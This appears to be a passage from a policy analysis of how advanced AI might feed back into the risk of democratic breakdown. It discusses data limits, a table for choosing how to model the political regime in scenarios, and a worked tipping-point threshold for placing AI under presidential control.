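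They then used small neural networks that let each effect vary with circumstances, and checked whether removing a relationship made forecasts worse. Both effects were necessary for accurate forecasts. The effect on civil society was strong in less democratic countries and levelled off in more democratic ones, a pattern that a single average can hide. Income also seemed to have no direct effect on democracy in the linear model, but in the flexible one its effect was negative in poor countries and positive in richer ones. Coppedge and colleagues do not claim to have shown what would happen if someone deliberately changed one of these factors.

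Their model looks back eight years at a time over a century of data. No country has had advanced AI for long enough to provide comparable data. If ten democracies eventually have it for five years each, that will give 50 country-years. The chance of exactly two breakdowns in that period would be 19% if the yearly risk were still 2%, and 23% if AI had tripled the risk. Researchers who observed two breakdowns would therefore learn very little about whether AI had raised the risk.

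In practice the problem would be worse, because this calculation treats the ten countries as independent. They would probably use AI from the same few companies, and governments might copy one another. A government that was already weakening its courts might also adopt AI faster, which would make AI look more dangerous than it was. Researchers can study single links, as the work on Chinese police purchases did for surveillance and protest, but measuring links separately doesn't show how strong the whole loop is.

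### Choosing among the four treatments

Whether to include the feedback should depend first on the decision the scenario is meant to inform. A lack of data is a weak reason to exclude it, because leaving it out amounts to assuming that its effect is zero, and there is no data to support that assumption either.

| Treatment | Decision at stake | Time horizon | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed regime | Would be the same under any likely regime | Usually a year or two | A stated reason why the regime doesn't matter |
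| Exogenous axis | Depends on the regime but can't affect it, such as a small ally's choice of AI supplier | Long enough for the regime to differ | A plausible range of regimes |
| Moderator | Concerns a system whose effects depend on who controls it, such as police facial recognition | As long as the system stays in use | Comparisons of similar systems under different regimes |
| Endogenous regime | Could change the regime, such as putting all advanced AI under the president | More than about two years after the AI milestone | A credible mechanism and a range of strengths |

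The rule is to use the lowest row that fits the decision and move up only if the horizon is too short for the feedback to matter. In the ten-year model with a gain of 0.5, the loop adds less than 2 points to the total risk in the first two years after AI arrives, but 8 points after five years. The horizon should cover the decision's effects and not just the events in the scenario, because a law that gives a president control of AI in 2028 may do most of its damage in 2035.

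When the evidence is too weak to give a single number, the author should try several and find where the best decision changes. Suppose that putting all advanced AI under the president would cut the risk of a foreign attack by 10 percentage points but would also start the loop, and that an attack and a breakdown of democracy would be equally bad. The move is worth making at a gain of 0.5, when the loop raises the risk of breakdown by 8 points, but not at a gain of 1, when it raises the risk by 24 points. The decision changes at a gain of about 0.57.

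Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that efforts to govern AI face deep uncertainty, and they propose principles for setting the risk thresholds that should trigger regulation. A tipping point like 0.57 could serve as one of these thresholds. Advisers who can't agree on the exact strength of the feedback may still agree on whether it is above or below that value.
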